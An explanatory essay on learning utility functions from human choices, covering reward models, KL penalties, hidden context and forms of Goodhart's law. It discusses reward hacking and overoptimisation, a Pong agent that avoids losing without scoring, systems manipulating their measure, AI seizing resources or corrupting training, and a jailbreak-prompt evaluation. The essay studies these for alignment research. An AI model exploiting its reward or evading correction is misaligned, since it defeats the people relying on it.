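# Learning human utility functions from choices when outcomes are complex and hard to judge

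## Utility functions, choices and the question of safety

Learning a utility function from human choices gives an AI system a goal that nobody has to write down. People choose between options, an algorithm searches for a function that assigns a number to each option and accounts for the choices, and the system then acts to score highly on that function. Developers already train chatbots in roughly this way. Researchers have also considered using the method for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Such a system could bring about results that differ from one another in thousands of respects and are very unlike anything people have chosen between. Many of those results would also be too complicated for people to judge. Whether anyone can make the method safe under those conditions depends partly on what "safe" means.

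The case for learning goals is that written goals tend to go wrong when a capable system pursues them. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a system that maximises the happiness the program detects. That system would score highest by making vast numbers of animatronic figures that mimic happiness, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Soares compares specifying goals with recognising cats. Nobody can write down a reliable criterion for a cat in a video, but a program can learn one from labelled examples, and perhaps it could learn to rate outcomes the same way.

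### Outcomes, utilities and choice data

An *outcome* is everything that follows from a decision that a person might care about, including the parts that nobody observes. Soares gives the example of an operator whose friend needs to hide. The system may take the friend to safety, or it may abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what he observes in the second case, though few people would prefer the actual outcome. A *dimension* is a respect in which outcomes can vary independently, such as the friend's actual safety or the content of the report.

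A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. A person's *true utility* is the ranking of outcomes that the person would endorse, expressed as numbers. Its existence is disputed because people contradict themselves. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, whose work is described in the Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction*, interpreted inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying true utility. One commenter on the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argued that anyone who accepts that courses of action can be ranked from worst to best has already accepted a utility function. Another replied that nobody knows how to spell out the standard that "best" refers to. The term is still useful to people who doubt that true utility exists, because without some standard nobody could call a learned function wrong.

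*Choice data* are the recorded decisions or comparisons that an algorithm learns from. The *learned utility* is the function that the algorithm fits to this data, and the system uses it in place of the true utility function.

### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer supplies a reward function, and a program searches for the behaviour, or *policy*, that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem: given behaviour that is already optimal, find the reward function that it optimises. They identified what they called degeneracy as the key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for one, makes any behaviour optimal. Their algorithms therefore added a rule of thumb, which favours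 the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. (How far choices can pin down what people value at all is a larger problem.)

Inverse reinforcement learning requires a demonstration of the task, but people can recognise some behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. They asked people to choose the better of two video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

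To get from comparisons to numbers, an algorithm needs an assumption about how utility produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If two options have equal utility, the rule gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility difference of 1 gives the higher option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Fitting the utility function means adjusting u to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule.

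Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every utility leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose and does not directly measure how much is at stake. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the rule as useful because it gives a simple quantity to minimise, and warns against reading the resulting score as an absolute utility. Christiano and colleagues modified the rule for their experiments by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

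### From comparisons to an optimised system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the now-standard pipeline for language models. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. The result is the *base policy*, the system's behaviour before anyone optimises it for a learned utility. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that serves as the learned utility. Developers often build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the base policy so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

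Left to itself, that last step can go wrong, because the policy may drift into answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the base policy, and the training maximises

average learned utility − β × KL(optimised policy ‖ base policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes the answers that the optimised policy produces, divides each answer's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the base policy, takes the logarithm, and averages. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. A policy that produces each of its answers about 2.7 times as often as the base policy did has a divergence of 1.

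*Best-of-n* selection is a simpler way to optimise that involves no further training. The system draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest learned utility. Researchers commonly put its divergence from the base policy at log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound and that the exact value can be much lower. If the base policy produces only two answers, each half the time, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice.

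Divergence thus gives reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection a common scale of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the base policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used that scale to study *overoptimisation*, the range in which the learned utility still rises while the true utility falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the general tendency of a measure to fail once someone optimises it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat divergence as a budget in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and note that performance can level off or get worse beyond a certain budget.

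In early tests by Christiano and colleagues, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each. They then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, though nobody had a formula for a good backflip. The method did worse when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not shown, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score any, and rallies went on without end.

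### The town-plan example

A learned utility function can fit every observed choice and still cause a system to make bad decisions. In an invented example, a planning system learns from residents' choices between town plans. Each plan has a score for green space and a score for quiet, and the residents' true utility is green + quiet. In every plan they have compared, the two scores were equal, perhaps because the parks were also the only places without traffic. The algorithm settles on 2 × green, which fits these choices as well as the true utility does.

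The learned utility function fits the choice data as well as the true one. For example, both functions give a plan with scores (3, 3) a utility of 6 and a plan with scores (2, 2) a utility of 4. Under either function, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that residents choose the greener plan 88% of the time. Any weighting of the two scores would fit equally well if the weights add up to 2, including 2 × quiet. Liu and colleagues state the general point that comparisons can identify only those directions in the reward model that affect differences between the options compared. Here, the comparisons determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them.

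Suppose the system searches beyond the familiar plans and finds one that turns the main roads into parkland and sends the traffic through residential streets. This plan scores 10 for green space and −10 for quiet.

| Plan (green, quiet) | True utility: green + quiet | Learned utility: 2 × green | Equally good fit: 2 × quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (10, −10) | 0 | 20 | −20 |

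The system chooses the new plan, with a predicted utility of 20, over the familiar plan worth 6, but the new plan is actually worth 0 to residents. It is an *extreme outcome*, far outside the range that the choice data cover. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables.

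The penalty for leaving the base policy helps here only if the developers set it correctly. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution of the penalised problem, in which the optimised policy multiplies each option's probability under the base policy by exp(u/β), where u is the learned utility, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base policy proposes the new plan a billion times less often than the familiar plan (3, 3), and the new plan's learned utility is 14 higher. With β = 1, the new plan's probability relative to the familiar plan's rises by a factor of about 1.2 million, and the system proposes it about once for every 800 proposals of the familiar plan. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 1.4 trillion, and the system proposes the new plan about 1,400 times as often as the familiar one. To choose a large enough β, the developers would have to know how badly the learned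 utility misjudges the new plan, which they cannot learn from the choice data.

### Two standards of safety

Whether the planning system is safe depends on the standard used. An *average-case standard* requires a small average error on familiar outcomes, and the system meets it. Suppose an auditor checks the learned utility on 1,000 familiar plans and the new one. The error is 0 for each familiar plan and 20 for the new one, an average of about 0.02. A *selected-outcome standard* requires that the outcome the system picks not be a disaster. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because the search picks the plan where the error is largest. There is also no limit on the harm. If quiet had fallen to −100, the predicted utility would still have been 20, but the true utility would have been −90.

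Ordinary testing addresses the average-case standard. If the auditor sets aside a tenth of the residents' choices and checks the predictions against them, 2 × green passes, because green space and quiet are equal in those plans too. Soares makes the same point with an old parable about a program trained to find tanks in photographs of woods. It did very well on photographs held back from training but badly on new ones, because the original tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one. He argues that if a training set neglects a dimension of value, the test set probably does too. Even when systems already optimise learned rewards, how well those rewards fit people's choices is a weak guide to how well the systems perform. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they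 predicted preferences led to policies of similar performance across 12 control tasks.

The average-case standard is still enough under some conditions. The essay *Low Stakes Alignment* argues that when no single decision matters much, developers can train on the decisions that come up and concentrate on average performance. If the planning system lays out one flower bed at a time, residents soon complain about noise, their complaints produce comparisons in which green space and quiet differ, and 2 × green no longer fits. The argument assumes that mistakes can be corrected before they do much damage, which requires, as the essay acknowledges, that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or to seize resources from people. If the planning system rebuilds the road network, residents don't get that chance to correct it. *Learning with Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event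 so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, and argues that conventional machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid one without strong statistical assumptions.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a learned utility function must cover depends on its intended use. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum. *Ambitious* value learning is learning a utility function for everything, good enough that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, the system could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. *Narrow* value learning is learning the preferences that matter within a task, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

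*What is ambitious value learning?* treats the ambitious version as a problem of definition and assumes unlimited computing power and data. It even allows placing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and recording what they do. A solution under these assumptions would still leave practical problems such as *distributional shift*, in which a learned function becomes invalid because the system meets situations unlike those in its data, as happens with the town plan.

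Narrow value learning can tolerate a wrong utility function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a system can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. Likewise, a planner that chooses only among plans of the familiar kind can use 2 × green as its utility function without harm. According to *What is narrow value learning?*, nearly all research on preference learning has narrow aims.

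The objection to stopping there is that people will eventually want plans better than any they could have devised, and such plans are unfamiliar almost by definition. Arbital's essay acknowledges this problem but argues that narrow methods will probably go further than they first appear to. A system could learn robust intermediate goals, such as keeping its users in effective control, and continue to ask them questions as circumstances change. This approach depends heavily on the concept of control, which the system would have to learn in a form that holds up under optimisation. Narrow tasks can also have high stakes. The example of a catastrophe in *Learning with Catastrophes* is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

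## What choices can reveal about what people value

More varied choices would correct the town-planning system, since the algorithm would learn green + quiet from enough comparisons of plans in which green space and quiet differ. Some ambiguities are harmless even if they remain. For example, multiplying every utility by ten changes neither the ranking of outcomes nor the decisions of someone who always picks the best one. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a harmful ambiguity that more data cannot remove. It arises because people make mistakes, and it remains even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

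### Planners and rewards

What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Mindermann and Armstrong represent what a person wants by a reward function R, and everything else, including reasoning ability, habits and biases, by a *planner* p. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, and any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π fits it perfectly.

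Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns the observed policy π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday and runs short of money every month. Each row of the table below explains all of this behaviour and predicts that he will buy another ticket next Friday.

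| Planner | Reward | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but overestimates small chances | Having money | Help him save the price of the ticket |
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Keep him buying tickets |
| Follows his habits whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all outcomes count the same |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Stop him from doing what he does now |
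| The first planner reversed | Not having money | Make him poor |

The last row relies on a double negation. A reversed planner does for R what the original would have done for −R, so reversing the reward as well leaves the behaviour unchanged.

A system that infers the wrong reward function can do almost as much damage as one that tries to do damage. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the same work, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) measure the damage by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score under the person's reward function and the score that the system achieves. For example, the best and worst policies might score 100 and −100 under the reward function that separates them most. A system whose policy scores 20 then has a regret of 80. The person's behaviour also fits the negated reward function, under which the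 same policy scores −20 when 100 was available, so its regret is 120. No policy can keep both figures below 100, which is half of the maximum.

### Simplicity and normative assumptions

Most of the explanations in the table look contrived, and scientists usually favour simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether that rule helps here. They measured the complexity of a planner–reward pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

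The argument starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward that explains the behaviour. A short instruction can apply the planner to the reward to produce the policy. Another short instruction can turn the policy into one of the crude pairs, for instance by assigning a reward of 1 to each action in the policy and adding a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Each crude pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair a one-character name, but only if they already knew that pair.

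Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the crude ones, because a sensible planner must contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a sensible pair has to include information that the policy does not. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity fails to single out the right explanation, because they prove that its opposite is about equally simple.

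People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Such an assumption concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The 2018 essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests two: that regret is a bad sign, and that lying about one's values resembles lying about facts. In the comments, a reader doubted that anyone could distinguish a business owner who pursues profit from one who pursues losses and always fails. The reply was that people have a strong prior expectation that others try to get what they want.

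The Bradley–Terry rule also assumes that people are more likely to choose the better option. This excludes the anti-rational explanations, but an algorithm that uses the rule would treat every consistent mistake as a preference and conclude that the man values lottery tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about earlier research that successfully inferred people's tastes in restaurants from their routes through a simulated town. That success depended on the researchers' decision to allow only six planners, none of them anti-rational.

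According to *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, keeping a system uncertain about the reward function does not remove the problem, because once the system has taken in all the evidence, it will average the remaining candidates and maximise the result. If it gives equal weight to a reward function and its negative, the average is zero for every outcome, so the system has no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

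### Improving on human decisions

A system that only imitates people needs no theory of their mistakes, but ambitious value learning aims to exceed human performance. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* justifies this aim on economic grounds, arguing that if safe methods cannot do better than people, developers will probably turn to unsafe methods that can.

The *easy goal inference problem* is a thought experiment about what exceeding human performance would require. A system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The table lets the system predict the lottery player's behaviour perfectly, including his purchase of the ticket. To serve him better than he serves himself, the system also needs a model of his mistakes, to determine which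 behaviour to discard and which to treat as expressing his values.

Ordinary machine learning cannot choose a model of people's mistakes, because it selects models by how well they predict, and every way of dividing the same behaviour into values and mistakes predicts it equally well. Researchers have usually assumed that mistakes are random noise around good decisions. This assumption is accurate enough for driving from one place to another, but people make large, systematic errors when designing a city or running a company. Listing all the ways people depart from their own goals may be as hard as fully describing human behaviour.

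Some researchers have tried to learn people's mistakes and values together. Mindermann and Armstrong describe one such method, which starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and then adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. The starting point acts as a normative assumption. Without such an assumption, the method would probably infer the negative of the true utility function, according to *Future directions for ambitious value learning*.

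### Wrong assumptions about what a person knew or planned

Besides allowing for mistakes in reasoning, an algorithm needs an accurate model of what a person could do, knew and planned. Steinhardt and Evans describe errors that follow when that model is wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walks. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Inferring preferences also requires deciding what counts as an action, since a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may reveal nothing about his values.

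In one numerical example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last possible day. One algorithm modelled her as rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally finished, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A second algorithm, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the immediate future, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Both were given the same behaviour, so the difference came entirely from their designers' assumptions about procrastination.

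Testing predictions may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make it less accurate than the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the objection that a better understanding of goals should improve many finer predictions, but they point out that, at the time, language models based on simple statistics of word sequences had predicted text better than those built on grammatical structure.

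A partial solution exists for false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who watches short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person prefers the clip in which the robot moves left, towards what is really a dead end, because she thinks that the left edge connects to the right one. An algorithm that assumes she knows the layout will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

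reward collected during the clip + the person's estimate of the reward still to come.

The algorithm fits the two terms separately, so the estimate captures her false belief and the reward captures her goal. The recovered reward function is provably correct even if her beliefs are wrong, as long as some reward function expresses her preferences and she expects the effects of any clip to wear off eventually. The second condition fails for someone who believes that some outcomes are permanent, and many of the outcomes that matter most for safety are permanent.

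### Hidden context

The choices discussed so far come from one person, but developers usually pool comparisons from many *annotators*, the people they ask to compare answers. The reward model's input does not include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input *hidden context*. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and the instruction the annotator was following.

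"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Most students benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

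For example, suppose 80% of customers are well off and assign a utility of 0 to an answer about the grant and 1 to an answer about something else. The other 20% are poorer and assign 20 to the grant answer and 0 to the alternative. The average utility is 4 for the grant answer and 0.8 for the alternative. But the grant answer is chosen in only 20% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a learned utility about 1.4 lower than the alternative's. If the poorer 20% assigned 2,000 to the grant answer instead of 20, the comparisons and the learned utilities would be the same.

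Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned utility ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that an option beats another, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. The Borda ranking agrees with average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but not in general. No other algorithm can guarantee agreement either, because comparisons record which option won but not by how much. They also note that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, a problem familiar from voting theory.

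Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile rank across people, with each person ranking all the available options. Because a percentile cannot fall below zero, an outcome that would ruin a minority of people loses no more points than if it were merely the option they liked least. This can also be an advantage, since average utility gives great influence to the people with the most intense preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

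They propose learning a range of utilities for each option, so that disagreement becomes visible. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but they did not give the model the standard used for each pair. They then scored pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. One of their models did so in 13% of cases when they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, and it was only two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness. Without this cautious scoring, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32% of cases, so the improvement did not come from the learned ranges alone. Cautious scoring worked because the two standards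 had already produced conflicting judgments in the data, so it cannot detect an outcome that all the annotators misjudge in the same way.

### Choices that reveal more

Difficult decisions can reveal more about values than easy ones. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), give the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test comes back negative, nobody would impose quarantine, so the decision shows nothing about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, people will decide differently, and their decisions show how they weigh the two.

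In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is therefore better when q is greater than c. A doctor who starts treating patients at a probability of 10% reveals that c = 0.1, which means she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If she saw only patients whose diagnosis was certain, any value of c between 0 and 1 would fit her decisions.

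The method also works for some imperfect doctors, such as one who considers only blood pressure and heart rate. It is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes an anti-rational doctor. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected loss. If those assumptions hold, her choices identify a trade-off that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

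Imperfect behaviour can also be informative when people are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's choices become nearly optimal on average, it can learn which option is best but not how the others compare. Someone who always picks thrillers might value them at 1 and everything else at 0, or might value every genre equally. The observer can learn the whole reward function if it assumes that the viewer keeps choosing inferior options at rates that reflect how much the viewer values them, as in the Bradley–Terry rule. The guarantee is weaker for options people rarely choose, such as outcomes they consider terrible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that this model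 of choice doesn't capture the real limits of human reasoning.

People can also say what they want. The lottery player might explain that he hopes to get rich, which would be evidence against his loving tickets for their own sake. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposes assuming that conclusions drawn from speech and from actions should mostly agree, and adding rules for resolving conflicts between them. At the time, its author knew of no work that had tried to resolve such conflicts. Formally, speech is another kind of behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would misstate his wishes as reliably as he acted against them. The proposal therefore has to assume that people are mostly sincere and know what they want. Most people would accept that for everyday wishes, but it is less plausible for outcomes nobody has thought about before.

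### Whether there is a utility function to find

All of these methods assume that people have a reward or utility function to infer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need to decide, that some of their values have no common scale, and that their preferences change over time and between contexts. On this view, an algorithm that fits a utility function to choices does not recover a function that already existed.

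A fitted utility function can misrepresent someone whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in music against a career in medicine and, when forced to choose, picks each half the time. The Bradley–Terry rule gives the two careers equal utility. It then implies that the person should choose a slightly better-paid career in music over medicine more than half the time, but they may be just as undecided as before. A single utility for each career cannot represent this indecision, so Tan and colleagues suggest representations that can, such as giving each option an interval of utilities.

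A related difficulty arises when people understand an outcome in a new way. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asked how someone should update a utility function defined over N dimensions after discovering that the world has N + 1. Societies face this question when a new technology makes old laws inadequate, and they answer it by debating and revising the laws. Earlier choices could not have revealed the answer, because nobody had a view about the new dimension at the time.

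Tan and colleagues think that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For broader systems, they propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards that fit the system's role, such as the standard of a good assistant. They describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive case for any one thesis. The proposal avoids assuming one complete ranking of outcomes. But somebody would still have to decide whether a highly unfamiliar outcome meets the agreed standard, and a system that learned the standard from human judgements would again need a way to identify which judgements were mistakes.

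### What this means for extreme outcomes

Some extreme outcomes are easier to learn about than these results suggest. Nearly everyone would reject an outcome that kills a city's inhabitants, whatever the alternative, so hidden context hardly matters and the Borda count ranks that outcome last. Interpreting these rejections correctly requires only a weak normative assumption. A system that mainly needs to avoid catastrophes may therefore not need a full model of human error.

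Comparisons still do not show *how bad* a catastrophe is. If an option loses every comparison, lowering its learned utility always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalize utilities far from zero so that the calculation has a definite answer, but the catastrophe's learned utility then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the learned utility is −10, and the system is evaluating a project that gains 5 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the catastrophe. The expected loss is 0.01, so the system goes ahead. If people's true utility for the catastrophe is −1,000,000, the expected loss is 1,000, far more than the gain.

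Choices between risks could in principle supply the missing number, as they do for the emergency doctor. If a person would give up at most 1 unit of utility to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the choice implies that the disaster has a utility of −1,000,000. But people misjudge very small probabilities, as Tan and colleagues point out. If this person treats one in a million as one in ten thousand, the same choice implies a utility of only −10,000, and the system has overestimated the harm a hundredfold. If the person treats the risk as zero and would give up nothing to avoid it, the system infers that the disaster does not matter. Correcting either error requires information about how the person perceives small risks, which the choices alone do not provide.

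All of this assumes that people recognise the catastrophe. If an outcome is too complicated to understand, people choose based on a description of it, and their choice reflects what they believe the description means. Marklund and Van Roy's method would include those beliefs in the person's estimate of what comes next, so the system would have to work out whether the outcome contains anything the person would object to. A complete record of human choices would include the person's response to every possible description of the outcome. The person would accept the outcome under some descriptions and reject it under others, so the system would still need a normative assumption to decide which responses to trust.

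## What happens to errors when a learned utility is maximised

A learned utility that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong at its maximum, because a search for the highest score favours overestimated outcomes. The harm depends on the kind of error and on how hard the system optimises.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can defeat its purpose. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads to a range where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated, as with the town plan that had plenty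 of parkland and terrible noise. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply once it optimises hard enough.

The other two forms are causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates the causal form with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In the adversarial form, the system manipulates the measure. The models in that study were too weak to do this, and the paper cautions against extrapolating its results to models that can.

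### Errors that behave like noise

The regressional form has a simple formula. Write the learned utility of an outcome as S = U + X, where U is the true utility and X is the error. Suppose that U and X are independent, average zero and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The best prediction of U from S is then a straight line with slope cov(U, S) / var(S). Independence makes the covariance equal to var(U) and the variance of S equal to var(U) + var(X), so

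expected true utility = score × var(U) / (var(U) + var(X)).

If the two variances are equal, the chosen outcome's predicted true utility is half its score, so a score of 4 predicts a true utility of 2 and the rest is error. The outcome is still the best choice available, since a higher score always predicts a higher true utility.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The correction can change the decision when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose var(U) is 1. A plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true utility of 2, while a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true utility of 2.4. A system that applies the formula therefore picks the plan with the lower score. But it needs to know how large the errors are, and it may not be able to learn that from the choice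 data for unfamiliar outcomes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the error distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 2, so that one outcome in 1,000 has an error above 10. If true utility is normal with a variance of 1, fewer than one outcome in 10²³ has a true utility above 10. An outcome that scores above 10 therefore almost always scores that high because of a large error, and its expected true utility is only about 0.3. For scores above 100, it is about 0.03. If the errors were instead normal with a variance of 1, the expected true utility for scores above 10 would be about 5.

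In this example, searching harder makes the result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this the strong form of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They show that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. The result depends on the error having the thicker tail. If true utility and error had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true utility at a score of 1,000 would still be 500 by symmetry, although a typical outcome with that score would have a true utility near either 1,000 or zero.

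Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not necessarily keep a system away from such outcomes. If the learned utility is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy stays within that divergence of the base policy and has an average learned utility above the target.

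The proof constructs a policy that makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. With the 1/x³ tail, the base policy produces an answer that scores above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that does so once in a hundred times raises the average score by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.15. The base policy produces scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ times. A policy that does so once in 100,000 times also raises the average by at least 10, but at a divergence of only about 0.0003. This construction fails with normal scores, because high-scoring answers become rare so quickly that moving to higher scores increases the divergence.

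If true utility is light-tailed, its average also stays near the base policy's when the divergence is near zero. The learned utility can therefore rise without limit while the person gains nothing, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but do not claim that training will find them. They think the divergence is more likely to grow too under the usual penalty. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. In their informal model, a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. Once the average score is high, the system loses little by giving up some quality to exploit larger errors.

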